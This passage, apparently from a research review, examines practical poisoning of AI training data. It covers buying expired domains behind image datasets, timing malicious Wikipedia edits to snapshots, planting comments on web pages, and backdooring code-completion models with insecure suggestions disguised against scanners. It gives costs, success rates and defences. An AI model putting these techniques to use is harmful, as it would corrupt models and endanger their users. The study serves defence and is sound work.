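To measure how much of each dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale, excluding names that squatters were reselling. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset $1,000 could buy at July 2023 prices. They later added three datasets from 2023. The last column multiplies each share by the size of the dataset.

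| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | The same in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
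| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 200 |

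An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images, by buying domains for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues write that $60 was enough for 0.01% of every dataset, but in the caption to their cost graph they write only that this was "often" true. They also write that $1,000 could buy control of 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset, which does not match their table.

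"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" stresses that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. An attacker can buy a larger percentage of an older dataset, but $1,000 buys far more images in the huge recent ones. If an attack needs a certain number of images rather than a certain share, the recent datasets are the better target.

A dataset can also be vulnerable from the day it is released. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release date, 30 August 2022, and found that less than $1,000 would buy domains that hosted 0.1% of its images. Collecting the image addresses had taken nearly a year, so some of the domains collected early had expired before the release.

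### Counting downloads without serving pictures

A bought domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards, and many users might already have a copy. To check for new downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets, the three with the most images and three chosen at random. For twelve months from August 2022, their server logged every request. It answered image requests with the standard "not found" error, so downloaders got the same result as if nobody owned the domain.

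The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. A visitor counted as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on the six domains, with at least one from each domain. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for addresses in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions, these rules reduced 2,401 visitors a month to 64. The order of the requests supports the count, because the lists are in random order and most of the visitors to one dataset's domains requested the addresses in the listed order.

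In total, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They give the counting period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain. The billion-image datasets had fewer complete downloads than the smaller ones because people mostly use subsets of them, such as LAION-Aesthetic.

### Poisoning without writing the captions

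The attacks on image-text models described earlier need very few pairs, but in those attacks the attacker wrote the captions. Someone who buys a domain cannot change the captions in the list, though they can choose domains whose captions already contain the words they want.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M. For each of ten object classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 pictures that had the class name in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy. The domains cost at most $1,000 in total. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced each class's 1,000 pictures with copies of a single unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP model on it. The model misclassified the substituted picture for 60% of the classes. In the same training run, they used captions that LAION had marked as unsafe to try to make an image filter flag ten harmless pictures as pornographic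 or otherwise unsuitable, and succeeded for 90% of them.

The poisoned examples for each target made up 0.00025% of the dataset. However, these results come from only one trained model and 20 targets. The attack also used a thousand copies of the same picture, which a developer's duplicate removal is designed to catch. Carlini and colleagues did not test slightly altered copies.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions, they searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one among the domains with more than ten images, and it belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed in some way by August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and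 found nothing malicious. A careful attacker who changed only a few pictures could have escaped this check.

### Hashes, and what they cost

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture next to its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. The download program hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one.

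Website owners resize, crop and re-encode their pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M came with, tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a different picture with the same hash.

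Hashes also work only if people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, the maintainers of six datasets added image hashes: the two Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The three datasets from 2023, released after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

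The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new weakness in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that no large dataset of the past decade had such checks, and that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The reviewers are right that security engineers already knew how to prevent this attack. But users have a good reason to skip the check, since they can get three times as many pictures without it.

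### The reissued LAION data

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It published a cleaned list of 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that it had computed hashes of the images in March 2023 because of the poisoning study. It later compared these hashes with child-protection groups' lists of known images and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

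The reissue is still a list of links, with no addresses collected after 2022. Since domains keep expiring, the share an attacker could buy has probably grown. LAION says that comparing hashes lets in only pictures it has already checked, but the comparison has to happen when somebody downloads the images, and it can only detect changes made after March 2023. If someone had bought a domain between the original collection and that date, LAION would have computed the hash from the attacker's picture.

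People still download the list. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, a notice titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled* replaces one copy of the original and directs users to the reissue. In May 2026, LAION's page for the English part of the reissue showed 1,781 downloads for the preceding month. In June, the counter showed 4,269. These figures count downloads of the list, not how many people then fetched the pictures or checked the hashes.

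### How an attacker can predict a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead offers regular snapshots of all its articles. Many language datasets use these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text collection.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs divided the articles among themselves and copied them in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. The order and speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, and the start time was public. That gives a simple prediction:

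> copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (article's copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Carlini and colleagues estimated when each article was copied into the last Wikipedia snapshot by checking which edits the snapshot contained, since Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit but not of each copy. The error was at most 27 minutes on average. They used these estimates to predict when each article would be copied into the next snapshot, and most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

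The attacker's edit also has to stay in place until the page is copied. Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to test this by editing Wikipedia themselves, so they collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by the words editors use in their comments and measured how long after the previous edit each one came. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 35% took more than 30 minutes and 32% took more than an hour.

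Suppose the last snapshot began at 01:00 and reached an article at 10:20 (these times are invented). If the next one begins at 02:00, it should reach the article at about 11:20. An attacker who edits at 11:10 needs the edit to last only ten minutes, but if the snapshot reaches the article 20 minutes early, it misses the edit. An edit at 10:20 avoids this problem but has to last an hour if the prediction is right. Based on measured reversion times, it has about a one in three chance of lasting that long.

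### What the 6.5% means

Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would end up in a snapshot as:

> A = the average over all articles of (1 − chance of a reversion before the latest possible copying time) × (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0)

The highest value of A for edits made at different intervals before or after the predicted time was 6.5%. This is far below one in three because the formula assumes worst-case timing for the attacker. It counts an edit as too late if the snapshot might already have passed the article, and otherwise requires the edit to last until the latest time the article could have been copied.

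In other respects the estimate favours the attacker. It assumes one malicious edit to every article, with no limits on editing and no blocked accounts. Carlini and colleagues say that limits and blocks would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also chose the best interval with hindsight. The reversion times come from ordinary editing, and editors would probably react faster if they noticed thousands of suspicious changes on the same day.

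The figure is perhaps more useful as an average chance of success per edit. The gibberish experiment used 250 poisoned documents. To get that many poisoned articles into a snapshot, an attacker would need to edit about 3,850 articles (250 ÷ 0.065). They could improve the odds by choosing rarely watched articles or repeating reverted edits. A subtle edit could also last much longer than the edits in the data, which include only those that were reverted.

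Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The median share of edits that would have succeeded was 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%, and the share was larger than in English for 22 of the languages. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copying times easier to predict. For some very small editions, such as Slovenian, the estimate is low mainly because there are too few edits to determine when the snapshot reached each article. None of the researchers was an active editor in any of these languages, so their lists of words used to identify reversions may be incomplete. Still, the result matters because multilingual datasets often rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

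### Random order and delayed release

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order so that attackers can't predict when a given article will be copied. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, a malicious edit would be online for about 10% of that period, so the snapshot would miss the edits to about 90% of targeted articles. This estimate no longer holds if the attacker uses other accounts to restore the edits.

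A delay would help even if the attacker knew when each article would be copied. Wikipedia could hold each copied article for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A delay would not stop an edit that looks correct to human readers.

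The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out and has since changed its snapshots. In January 2026, a developer confirmed on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker, that they had stopped the mid-month run. A new export system has replaced the old one, whose files Wikimedia now marks as deprecated on its download page. In *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, on Phabricator, the developers say they made the move because they can guarantee a more dependable service. A monthly export gives an attacker fewer chances, but anyone can still predict its date. The 6.5% estimate describes the old system, and it may or may not be possible to predict when the new one copies a particular article.

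### Advice from security agencies

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies call attacks through bought domains and timed edits viable threats that require no particular sophistication. They advise dataset maintainers to attach hashes and recheck the listed web addresses regularly, and users to discard any file that fails the hash check. They also advise publishers of snapshots to randomise the snapshot order or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.

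Data crawled from the open web has no original list to compare it with and no trusted editor. The agencies suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and advise organisations that cannot check such data to avoid using it for now. They admit that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering it.

The guidance is not independent evidence that the attacks work, because the agencies took its prices and its 6.5% figure from Carlini and colleagues and report no actual case. They also describe the Wikipedia result as a demonstration that attackers could poison as much as 6.5%, although nobody had edited any articles. One general measure they recommend is adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison, but in Souly and colleagues' later experiments, clean data mixed with the poison did little to weaken a backdoor.

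### From a changed dataset to a changed model

Buying a domain changes nothing in a corpus that already contains the text. Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, saves the pages themselves, as do many language datasets built from it. A new owner can only publish something on the domain and wait for the next crawl. The $60 figure therefore applies to image datasets that users download link by link, and is weak evidence of the cost of poisoning a language model.

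If editors revert a malicious Wikipedia edit soon after a snapshot captures it, the edit appears only in that snapshot, and developers who use another one won't train on it. Text extraction, duplicate removal and quality filters may also remove the edit before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that earlier work on bought domains and Wikipedia edits did not track the poison through these steps. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* cites the 6.5% estimate as evidence that poisoning on this scale is practical, but its own experiments insert the poison directly into the training data.

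## Does text posted on ordinary websites reach training corpora?

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let visitors add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on such a page would end up in a pretraining corpus.

The researchers took pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced the comments in their own copies with poison, and ran the copies through the curation steps behind Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open language model Olmo 3. They posted nothing on real websites. Each poisoned comment was a question with an answer and averaged 37.5 words.

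### From 100,000 pages to 134

The estimate multiplies three measured rates:

> P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)
> = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

This is 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the calculations below use 0.13% because it follows from the measured rates. The last rate combines three filters, so for every 100,000 crawled pages the losses look like this:

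| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The 3.4% figure comes from a search of 181,857 pages for signs of comment software such as WordPress. Resiliparse, which extracts the text for Dolma 3, removed the comment along with menus and other clutter in 28.1% of cases.

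The heuristic filters in *Olmo 3* (2025) are simple rules that remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A page must also contain at least two very common English words, and a language-identification program must rate it more than 65% likely to be in English. The quality filter is a small classifier that the Olmo developers trained to tell clear explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. They set a different passing score for each topic.

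These filters all evaluate the whole page, so one short comment has little effect on the result. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages survived filtering instead of 5.5%, a difference they do not consider significant. They also had a language model reword comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not clearly improve.

### How many comments make 250 documents?

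Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 into the corpus. But 96.6% of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post nothing there. The number of comments they would actually have to post is much smaller:

> 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

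That is a little above the roughly 3,850 Wikipedia edits needed to get 250 altered articles into a snapshot, and the Wikipedia figure doesn't account for filtering.

Many comment sections also require an account. In a breakdown by platform, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without one. An attacker limited to such pages would have to try about 820,000 random pages, but would still post about 6,300 comments. The 23% is a rough guide, because the breakdown includes more pages with comments than the main estimate has pages in total.

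Spam protection is the larger uncertainty. Graf and colleagues confirmed that automated comments appear on a page and survive extraction, but they tested this on their own WordPress installations, whose default settings allowed anonymous comments. A saved copy of a real page does not show whether the site checks new comments for spam or holds them for moderator approval. If such checks stopped nine out of ten comments, the attacker would have to submit 63,000.

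The figure of 250 may not apply to comments either. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much poisoned text. The filters might also reject gibberish more often than the fluent questions and answers whose survival Graf and colleagues measured.

### Copies of the same page

Removing duplicates made no difference in this simulation, but all the pages came from a single snapshot. The Olmo developers combined 104 snapshots. The heuristic and English filters left 38.7 billion documents, and deduplication reduced these to 9.7 billion. If deduplication also removed three quarters of the poisoned pages, the attacker would need about 25,000 comments.

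The real loss is probably smaller, because many duplicates are copies of the same page from different crawls, and one copy stays in the corpus. The Olmo developers kept the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-identical documents. This helps an attacker who comments on an old page, because the copy with the comment replaces the earlier clean ones. It hurts the attacker if a moderator deletes the comment before the page is crawled again. The developers also repeated the highest-quality pages up to seven times in training, which would repeat any comments on those pages too.

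The Olmo figures support the simulation for the earlier filters. Of the initial 252.6 billion documents, 15.4% passed the heuristic and English filters, compared with 11.6% of the pages with planted comments.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. However, the two figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of documents that have already passed most of the filters. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would also have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to outsiders, which is far more than one attacker could use.

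### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertisers can also place text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but 76% of the slots held separate embedded pages whose contents the extraction program could not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray program code. These results cover advertising space sold automatically through networks, and leave out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content and an extractor may well keep.

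Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested about 300 pages for each kind of poison:

| Poison | What they looked for after rewriting | Share of pages |
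|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | Verbatim repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters. It protects much less against false claims, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. It also requires far more computation than a simple filter.

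### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models on this kind of poison. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each of three pairs of brands, always favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They used 40 of each 60 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The five models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

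In the test, they compared the probability that a model gave to an answer favouring one brand with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A model without a preference scores 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score of a clean model of the same size:

| Model | Poisoned tokens at 0.001% | Shift at 0.001% | Shift at 0.1% | Shift at 0.1% after fine-tuning |
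|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

With 0.1% poison, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples reduced the shift to 2.6 points, which may be partly chance because there were only 20 test questions per pair of brands. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning.

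At 0.001% poison, the shift grows with model size, but so does the number of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model shifted 9.5 points when 0.01% of its data, or 260,000 tokens, was poisoned. The 709-million-parameter model shifted a similar 11.1 points with 284,000 poisoned tokens, only 0.001% of its data. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

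These runs used far more poison than the 250-document calculation suggests. For the largest model, 0.1% is 52 million tokens, or about a million 50-token comments. Since roughly 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering, an attacker would have to post about 26 million. Even the 0.001% run would take about 260,000. The experiment shows that comment-style text can change a model's preferences, but not that a few thousand comments would be enough.

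Graf and colleagues formatted most of the poison as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Plain text without labels worked almost as well on the largest base model, with a shift of 18.2 points, but this shift disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Other extractors and corpora

The 0.13% comes from one open pipeline, and the choice of extractor alone can change which pages a developer keeps. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one extractor. They recommend combining the results, which increased the amount of usable text by up to 71%. A developer who does this will probably also keep more comments.

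*FLUX* (2026) describes most Common Crawl pipelines as sharing a basic design of rules against repetition, a language check and a quality threshold. Some developers depart from this design. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from both commercial suppliers and Common Crawl, with separate filters for mathematics, code, science, English and other languages. A multilingual developer would also keep many of the pages that failed Dolma 3's English filters. Graf and colleagues suggest that languages with little text online may be easier to poison, because the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text in those languages.

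For closed models, there is only indirect evidence that unwanted web text gets into the training data. A string usually becomes a single token if it is common in the text used to build the model's vocabulary. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found tokens for pornography and online gambling among the more than 1,600 long Chinese tokens of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This suggests that large amounts of spam reached OpenAI's data, although a developer may build the vocabulary before filtering the text for training. The study also estimated that 2–3% of the Chinese text in mC4, an open multilingual corpus, was polluted in this way.

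### Sites that crawlers miss or must avoid

Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so their estimate doesn't account for the chance that Common Crawl never visits a site. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found 7,787 working websites in a random sample of registered Slovak domains. About a quarter of them (2,010) appeared in Common Crawl's snapshots from July to September 2026. An attacker can improve the odds by choosing sites that earlier snapshots included.

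A website can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl respects such requests, but few ordinary sites make them. Lawenda examined the sites on Common Crawl's lists for five countries and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, since sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely get onto its lists.

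Popular sites opt out more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites blocked Common Crawl. A quarter of the top thousand sites and 34.2% of news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual accuracy blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Opt-outs therefore do little to reduce the number of pages open to an attacker, and they remove some of the most reliable text that would otherwise appear alongside the poisoned text.

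An opt-out also leaves earlier copies in place. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) notes that Common Crawl checks for opt-outs only when it visits a page, so a site that blocks crawlers today and the comments on it may still be in older snapshots. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, the developers went through every snapshot since 2013 and removed sites that had opted out.

### Keeping comments out

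A developer could remove comment sections during text extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a documented setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura, the extractor used for the widely used FineWeb corpus, has an option to leave comments out. But developers would also lose useful discussions, and on a forum the posts are the main content.

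Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to flag newly added comments. They did not test any of these defences. Comparing copies would catch a comment added to an old page, but would be less useful for a new page with only one saved copy.

Website owners could require accounts, limit how quickly visitors can post, and moderate comments. In the breakdown by platform, WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once. Lawenda's data on opt-outs suggest that defaults matter more than optional settings. When a web platform turned on an AI opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, while at most 2.1% had settings that owners needed to switch on themselves.

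## Can public code repositories poison coding models?

Anyone can publish whole projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each project's files are kept in a repository, which its owner can change at any time. Companies that train coding models gather files from thousands of repositories, so an attacker with a free account can contribute files they wrote entirely themselves, rather than just a comment on somebody else's page.

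Code also suits an attacker because a program can work correctly and still be insecure, so a programmer who accepts an insecure suggestion is less likely to notice a problem than someone who gets gibberish from a model. The attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger into anyone's input either. For example, programmers who encrypt data all write much the same call to an encryption library, and that call can serve as the trigger.

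### Stars for sale

Developers often choose training repositories by how many stars GitHub users have given them. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *You Autocomplete Me* that 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular Python projects in a 2020 archive of GitHub. One person with many accounts can inflate a repository's star count, and several online services advertised stars, forks and followers for sale. The owner of an already popular project can add files to it without needing fake stars.

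Schuster and colleagues put the poisoned files directly into their own training data instead of publishing a repository or buying stars. In the later studies described below, the files were also added directly. The success rates therefore apply to files that a developer has already selected for training.

### Weak encryption as the first suggestion

Schuster and colleagues attacked two code-completion models, both of which they trained on 2,800 of the most starred Python repositories. One was based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The other was Pythia, a smaller model used in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor and unrelated to the Pythia language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

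They tried to promote three insecure choices that still turn up in real programs. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption and reveal patterns in the data. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an eavesdropper steal login details. The third was using too few rounds of the calculation that turns a password into a key. A program should run at least 1,000 rounds to slow down anyone guessing the password, and the poisoned model suggests far fewer.

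For each choice, the attacker took 800 ordinary files and inserted a line with the insecure option. For ECB and SSLv3 they added another 800 files with harmless uses of the same libraries, to keep the model accurate on related code. The table shows how often the GPT-2 model then ranked the insecure option first:

| Insecure option | No poison | Attack on everyone | Attack on one project: its files | Attack on one project: other files |
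|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0.0% | 100.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

The model's accuracy on other code did not fall. Pythia was harder to poison. It ranked SSLv3 first in 39.5% of cases after the attack aimed at all users, but it never ranked ECB first.

The unpoisoned GPT-2 model already had ECB among its top five suggestions every time, so the attack only had to move it higher on the list. The test files were also partly artificial, because Schuster and colleagues inserted the relevant lines at random places in real code.

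### Attacking one project's programmers

An attacker may target only one company or project, which makes the attack less likely to be discovered. Many projects have a textual signature, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module, that appears near the top of most of their files and almost nowhere else. The attacker writes some files that combine this signature with the insecure option, and others with the secure option and no signature. The attack on the GPT-2 model took 3,000 files of each kind.

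The last two columns of the table show that the attack often affected files outside the chosen project. The model ranked the insecure option first about twice as often in the chosen project's files as in other files, but the rate in other files was still at least 22%. Pythia's rates for SSLv3 differed more, at 96.7% in the chosen projects and 11.7% elsewhere.

Schuster and colleagues also tested an attacker who fine-tunes the finished model directly. This attacker got the insecure option ranked first in 70–74% of cases in the chosen projects and less than 1% elsewhere. The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 0% to 73% for ECB in a targeted project, comes from this stronger attacker. For ECB, an attacker who supplied only data did just as well as the stronger one when attacking everyone, so control of training mainly helped limit the attack to chosen projects.

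### Hiding the poison from code scanners

A developer can run a static analysis tool, which searches code for known insecure patterns without running it, and drop the files it flags. Such a tool can find Schuster's poisoned files because they contain the insecure code openly. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tests two ways around this. The first, Covert, places the poisoned code in comments and documentation, which these tools usually ignore but language models learn from. A developer who knows what to look for can still find it with a text search.

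The second, TrojanPuzzle, leaves part of the insecure code out of the training data. The attacker makes many copies of an example and replaces one telling word in the insecure code with a different random word in each copy. The same random word appears earlier in the file, so the model learns to copy whatever word it finds there. The attack works only if an ordinary line near the top of a real program already contains the missing word, which the model then copies to complete the insecure code. For three of the four weaknesses tested, 88–98% of the relevant files had such a line, but for the fourth 37% did.

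Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, Salesforce's family of open code models, on 80,000 Python files, 160 (0.2%) of which were poisoned. They gave the model unfinished programs and counted the attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure code. The table gives averages over the four weaknesses and three passes through the data. "Plain" is Schuster's approach, which does not hide the poison.

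| Attack | 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Before poisoning, the smaller model gave the insecure code in about 4% of cases by the same measure. Moving the poison into comments barely lowered the attack's success rate, while leaving out part of the code halved it.

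Doubling the dataset halved the poison fraction but reduced the attack's success only slightly. For one weakness, which lets users read files they should not be able to read, the researchers tripled the dataset to 240,000 files and saw no significant difference. This agrees with the later finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Extra training passes over the same data, however, made the attack less effective. TrojanPuzzle's success rate for the same weakness fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten.

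Counting an attack as successful when at least one of ten suggestions is insecure makes it look stronger than it would to a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time. When Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the plain attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, 22 of 40 unfinished programs (55%) got at least one insecure suggestion in ten, but only 154 of the 400 suggestions (39%) were insecure. Both groups also reported the best result from three settings for the model's randomness.

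### Disguising the suggestion as well

TrojanPuzzle hides the flaw in the training data, but the model still writes it out in full for the programmer. Yan and colleagues found that static analysis or GPT-4 could flag all the insecure suggestions produced by the three earlier attacks, so a programmer who scans code before using it would see a warning.

CodeBreaker disguises a security flaw in both the training data and the trained model's suggestions. The attacker asks GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that it does the same thing but is harder to recognise, runs scanners on the result, and repeats this until they no longer flag it. A second round of rewriting continues until language models miss the flaw too. A coding model trained on the disguised code learns to suggest it.

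The 350-million-parameter CodeGen model was trained on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. When the trigger was a particular comment that few programmers would write by chance, the model produced the insecure code disguised against GPT-4 in 185 of 400 suggestions after one pass through the files and 141 after three. When the trigger was an import line that web programmers commonly use, the figures were 175 and 116. Without that line, 31 suggestions were insecure after one pass and 12 after three, so the backdoor was less selective than with the comment.

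Yan and colleagues tested the disguise on 15 kinds of weakness. They had used three of the five static analysis tools to help guide the rewriting, and those three flagged none of the rewritten code. CodeQL, which they had not used for this, still caught 38% of the rewritten versions of one weakness. GPT-4 missed the flaw in 129 of 150 checks. In a wider test of 30 weaknesses disguised to evade GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 missed 29 and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25.

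These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well detect more. A stricter filter also discards good code. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used the same programming techniques as the disguises.

Disguised code also looks less natural. On a scale where 1 means the code's structure is unchanged, versions that got past static analysis averaged between 0.60 and 0.92, depending on the weakness. Those meant to get past GPT-4 scored between 0.24 and 0.75. Hiding a flaw from a strong scanner may therefore make it more noticeable to a person.

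### Writing code from a description

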